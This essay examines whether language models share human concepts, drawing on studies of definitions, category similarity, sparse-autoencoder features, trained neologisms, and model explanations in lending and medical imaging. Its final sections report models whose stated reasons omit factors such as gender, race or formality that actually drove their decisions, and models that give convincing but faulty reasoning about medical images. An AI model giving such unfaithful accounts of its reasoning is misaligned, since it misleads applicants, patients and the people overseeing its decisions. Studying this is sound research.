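Language models already use our words, whereas AlphaZero had no words for its plans and researchers had to invent a name for the pattern of cancer cells next to fat. Asked what "default" means in a loan agreement or "malignant" in a pathology report, a language model will normally give a definition that a banker or a doctor would accept. Philosophers dispute whether such sentences mean anything, as the SmartCredit case showed, but people act on them as if they do.

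Words also matter more in a language model than in a classifier. The developers of a hospital's risk score could rename the label column without changing any of the model's weights. But a language model computes its answer from the words it is given, so replacing "high risk" in a question with "likely to fall ninety days behind" changes the computation and may change the answer. People and the model both use the phrase "high risk", but the model may not apply it to the same cases as people do, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer.

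### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often take a correct definition as a sign that a student has understood a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask whether this is a safe inference for language models. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which marks every relevant definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for instance, will get the definition and every example wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S can therefore settle whether a person has the concept:

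if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A language model might answer everything in S correctly and still have a different f. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, the models wrongly classified about 28 per cent of examples. They also failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to write an example of the concept, and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit. (The study reports 0.55 for classification because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing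 scores 1.)

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and halves all three figures, although the study doubled only the first. Its better objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, but the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

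The formal definition is also strict, since a single mistake outside S makes f different from f\*, and a poet who understands haiku may still miscount a syllable. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well as a definition before looking at ten further questions, the results improved only modestly. But somebody who answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

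In another test, which needed no comparison with people, they asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it separately whether its text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, so it hardly had a single interpretation of these concepts to compare with ours. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, contradicted itself in only 2 per cent. Yet it made more mistakes in editing than its sister model DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that a model can apply a concept consistently without applying it as we do.

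### Whether newer models still show the gap

Developers have since replaced all seven models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites the potemkin result as evidence that language models' understanding in use is "real but uneven". Studies of newer models suggest that the best of them rarely fail to apply a definition they are given. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that each give a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0 per cent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0 per cent of the time.

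Familiar words still make a problem easier for many models. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) wrote 500 family puzzles, each in two versions. For example, in one version Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is Eric's parent, and the model has to work out how Julia is related to Eric. The other version defines "wug" as sibling and "nuk" as parent, then gives the same facts using those words. The answer to both is "aunt". The table shows the share of correct answers when models replied at once and when they could reason first.

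| Model | Familiar words, at once | New words, at once | Familiar words, after reasoning | New words, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Some of Qwen3.8-27B's failures were only answers that weren't on the list of accepted terms. But a reader who fully grasped the definitions would do about equally well on both versions, and the models come close to this only when they have room to reason. A similar gap appears in reasoning about other minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model was right 99.4 per cent of the time when identifying what characters in short stories knew or believed, but only 27.5 per cent of the time when it had to apply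 this knowledge, and that part of this loss was recoverable.

The problem is harder when a document gives a common word a special meaning on a page the model wasn't given. In one contract that Wu and Xiao used, "Trademarks" meant only the names on an attached list, and another clause required a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was given only that clause and wrongly answered that the distributor must report a similar name that was not on the list.

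Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and withheld the definitions. GPT-6-astra answered 4.2 per cent of questions incorrectly when a word had its usual meaning, 12.7 per cent when the word was invented, and 36.5 per cent when a common word had a new meaning. A word that people and the model appear to share was therefore more misleading than an invented one.

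A person who saw only part of a contract might make the same mistake, though a careful one would ask whether the term was defined elsewhere. The models gave little sign that they were missing a definition. When DeepSeek V4 Flash's first answer to one of these questions was wrong, it repeated the same mistake in all ten further attempts 41 per cent of the time. For redefined common words, its stated confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. Its own explanation of the word raised accuracy only from 70 to 71 per cent, while the true definition raised it to 97 per cent. In real contracts, the definition corrected only about half the errors, but this result is less certain because a model drafted the answer key, and two other models both agreed with the key on only 13 of 20 contract questions.

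Credit files contain words that lenders define in their own way. If a lender counts a loan as in default only once a payment is ninety days late, a language model that reads "has never defaulted" without that definition may describe someone who always pays sixty days late as punctual.

### Comparing whole systems of categories

Psychologists also study concepts with odd-one-out tasks, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, some made by people and some by two early models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Each group's choices could be explained by 66 dimensions, such as how closely an object is connected with animals, and the models' dimensions corresponded closely to people's.

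People disagree with one another on this task, so no model can match every person's choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even an ideal predictor would match individual choices about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The model LLaMA3-70B's predictions fell somewhat short of that limit.

Language models may resemble us more than classifiers do. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares two image networks with the same design and training pictures. One learned to assign category labels, and the other learned from a language model's representations of the scenes. The second network matched people's similarity judgements better, perhaps because a fixed label discards the many ways two scenes can be partly alike.

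Language models match people's categories better than they match people's judgments of which members are typical. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s and grouped them by the numbers that more than 40 language models use to represent them. The match between these groups and the psychologists' categories was about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. People also rate some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, they rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation between the model's representations and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

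Those results come from the models' internal numbers, which can differ from the models' answers to questions about robins. They also exclude models such as GPT-5, whose internal numbers are not public. Still, such a difference could matter to a lender. A loan officer and a model might agree on which facts are signs of financial trouble but disagree about which are clearest, and their verdicts would then differ mainly on borderline applicants.

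Concrete objects are also an easy test. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) finds closer agreement on furniture and containers than on animals and food. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* reports that people consider "in" more concrete than "because", while models rate all such words as equally abstract. "Creditworthy" and "high risk" are more like the abstract concepts in *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which asks people and models what properties they associate with each concept. Models relied much more on verbal associations than people did, and even the best models remained far from human levels of agreement.

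### Giving a name to something inside a network

Researchers can also study what a model means by a word by looking for the concept inside the model. In a famous example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit, the "sentiment neuron", whose value depended on whether the review was favourable. They could use that unit alone to classify film reviews as positive or negative with about 92 per cent accuracy. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that a name like "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that the network's concept is the same as their own.

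The name "sentiment neuron" also misleadingly suggested that the concept was located in a single neuron. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest reported that a classifier did almost as well without the sentiment neuron, and that 100 units chosen at random could do better than the neuron alone. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben reviewed research of this kind in 2023 and concluded that networks may well learn human concepts, along with non-human ones, but that the evidence is against them storing each concept in a single unit.

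Many researchers therefore look for patterns that involve many units at once. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity in one layer of the first as a sum of a few ingredients:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the list of numbers in the layer, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is the amount of that pattern present. There may be millions of patterns, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many of them at once as well as for reconstructing a badly:

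‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where â is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly the second part counts. Researchers then read the passages in which a pattern is strongest, often with another language model's help, and give it a name. To test the name, they can raise the amount of the pattern artificially and see how the output changes. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also when the model received photographs of the bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

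This is strong evidence that the pattern is related to the bridge, but a good name must also not fit passages where the pattern is inactive. Suppose researchers call a pattern "missed payment" because it is active in 500 passages and 480 of them mention missed payments. If the collection contains 2,000 passages about missed payments, the pattern is inactive in 1,520 of them. Someone who read only the passages where the pattern was strongest would not see any of those 1,520.

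A feature can miss some cases of the concept it seems to represent. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a feature that seemed to indicate words beginning with S but was inactive for the word "short", where a more specific feature was active instead. Features also split into narrower ones in larger autoencoders. Anthropic's smallest autoencoder, with about a million features, had one for San Francisco, a larger one had two, and the largest had eleven. So the number of concepts researchers find depends partly on the size of the autoencoder they train. Which features they find also depends on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and the autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

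These faults limit what people can do with the names. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders and found that a simple classifier trained directly on the layer's activity did better. But such a classifier, like TCAV, can find only concepts that people have already thought of. The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal others.

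### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that people coin new words for what they find in models instead of borrowing old ones. A new word reminds people that they don't yet know what it covers. It is also easier to combine with other words than a paragraph of explanation is.

Their method gives the new word to the model first. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a word w with an embedding E_w and use it in prompts, each paired with a response they want (y₊) and one they don't (y₋). Training then looks for the embedding that makes the wanted responses more likely:

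choose E_w to minimise the average of L(x, y₊, y₋)

where x is a prompt that contains w, and L is large when the model favours the unwanted response. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

In two of their tests, the researchers taught human concepts to Gemma, a small open model from Google. When they asked for answers of 600 words or more, or of another set length, the original model never complied on the test questions. It complied much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. The researchers used the other new word to ask for variety, and tested it with a guessing game. Someone guessing at random has a 69 per cent chance of finding a number from 1 to 9 within ten tries (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance after a hundred tries. Its guesses were much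 more varied with the new word.

They also tried to learn a concept from the model. They had Gemma score its own responses from 1 to 5 and trained a new word to elicit the ones it scored highly. Responses averaged 3.8 when the request asked for an "extremely [new word]" answer. They hadn't trained the word in negative sentences, but with "extremely not" before it, the average was 3.2 and Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe. People can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but they have to read the responses to learn it. Until they do, the word is like Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish", which people can use without knowing what it picks out.

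A model may be able to help by describing the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven concepts and asked Gemma what each meant. They checked a description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring how much the responses changed. In the table, 100 per cent is the change found in the training examples.

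| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms worked even though no person would have chosen them. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models thus shared a use of "lack" that English speakers don't have.

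The check measures a description's effect, and a description can have the right effect without the right meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, to break off, or to refuse. Such replies count as wrong, so the description scored 127 per cent, but they would be useless to a teacher who wanted plausible false answers for a quiz. Gemini also contributed to the longer descriptions, which it wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

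### Whether scale or existing words would be enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disagree that larger models will come to share our concepts and so make new words unnecessary. They argue that people still can't explain why a meaningless change to a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer completely, and that systems that surpass us will have more concepts we lack. Their second point is stronger, since AlphaZero became harder to follow as it got better at chess. But that point applies mainly to tasks where a model learns from something other than human text and judgement.

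The evidence is mixed on whether larger models' concepts are closer to people's. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares five models with 20 people who rated 766 words on ten dimensions. The larger models were closer to people overall, though not on every dimension. *The Grounding Gap* finds no such improvement for abstract concepts. In Shani's study, BERT, an old model with 340 million parameters, matched human categories as well as models a hundred times its size. Scale has made models much better at using our definitions, as GPT-6-astra's results show, but it can't give them a lender's private definition of "default".

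Another view is that existing words are sufficient, because people can always describe a new concept at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome, as if people had to explain what a house was every time they mentioned one. Their later results partly support the view that existing words are sufficient, since ordinary descriptions worked nearly as well on average as the new words. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen concepts such as flattery that English already has words for. A fairer test would use a concept that nobody can name. Their closest attempt was a new word for responses to which a stronger model would assign higher probability. The word succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when they showed the model five examples instead.

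### When a language model judges a loan or a scan

Lenders and doctors may not need to name every concept in a language model if they can rely on the reasons it gives. But there is reason to doubt that models can reliably judge even definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested six model configurations on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and on altered versions that left out a phrase or swapped some words. GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, rejected 96 per cent of the altered definitions but also 67 per cent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted three-quarters of the correct definitions but also 37 per cent of the altered ones.

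Some of these "errors" are only disagreements with a strict standard, which may include details that an expert would take for granted. Opus's explanations are more revealing, because it gave mistaken reasons for about 10 of the 50 correct definitions it rightly accepted. In another case, the definition of a way of managing computer memory no longer included where the data went. Opus supplied the destination in its explanation but still accepted the definition as complete, when the omission should have led it to reject the definition.

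In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, where a feature of an application changes a language model's decision but doesn't appear in its explanation. They tested models on loan approval, hiring and university admissions. Their software proposes features that might matter, rewrites each application to vary one of them, and compares the decisions. It flags a feature if varying it has a statistically significant effect and the models seldom mention it as a reason. Across the three tasks, it flagged the applicant's English proficiency, formality of writing, gender and race.

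Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 loan applications, each in a formal and an informal version with the same financial facts. The model approves both versions of 600 applications, neither version of 340, only the formal version of 50, and only the informal version of 10. Chance alone would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 50 to 10, so formality must affect some decisions. But the wording makes no difference for the other 940 applicants, and the reasons the model gives them, such as high debts, may be accurate.

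If formal writing predicts repayment, the model's decisions could be good even though some of its explanations were wrong. Some applicants would read that their debts were too high when a more formal letter would have got them the loan. An American lender that copied those explanations into its refusal letters could breach its duty to state the principal reasons accurately.

Explanations of medical images can be wrong in a similar way. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft, tested leading models, including GPT-5, on questions about such images. The models often chose the right answer even when the researchers removed the image, because the text of the question gave enough clues. They also produced convincing but faulty reasoning. If a model writes that a mole is malignant because its border is irregular, a dermatologist will understand the explanation and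 may see the same border, but the model may have based its verdict on the patient's age and history in the accompanying note.

People use a model's explanations of its own answers to predict what it will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that they predict better when a new question concerns a criterion that the explanation stated explicitly. A plausible detail that had no effect on the model's answer can also mislead them.

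A lender can check a model's stated reason for refusing a loan by changing the relevant fact and running the application again. If the stated reason is a short employment history, the lender can enter ten years instead of one. A changed decision would be good evidence that the reason counted. The reason may still have counted if the decision stays the same, because the applicant's debts might have been enough for a refusal on their own. To find out, the lender would have to enter lower debts and see whether the length of employment then makes a difference.
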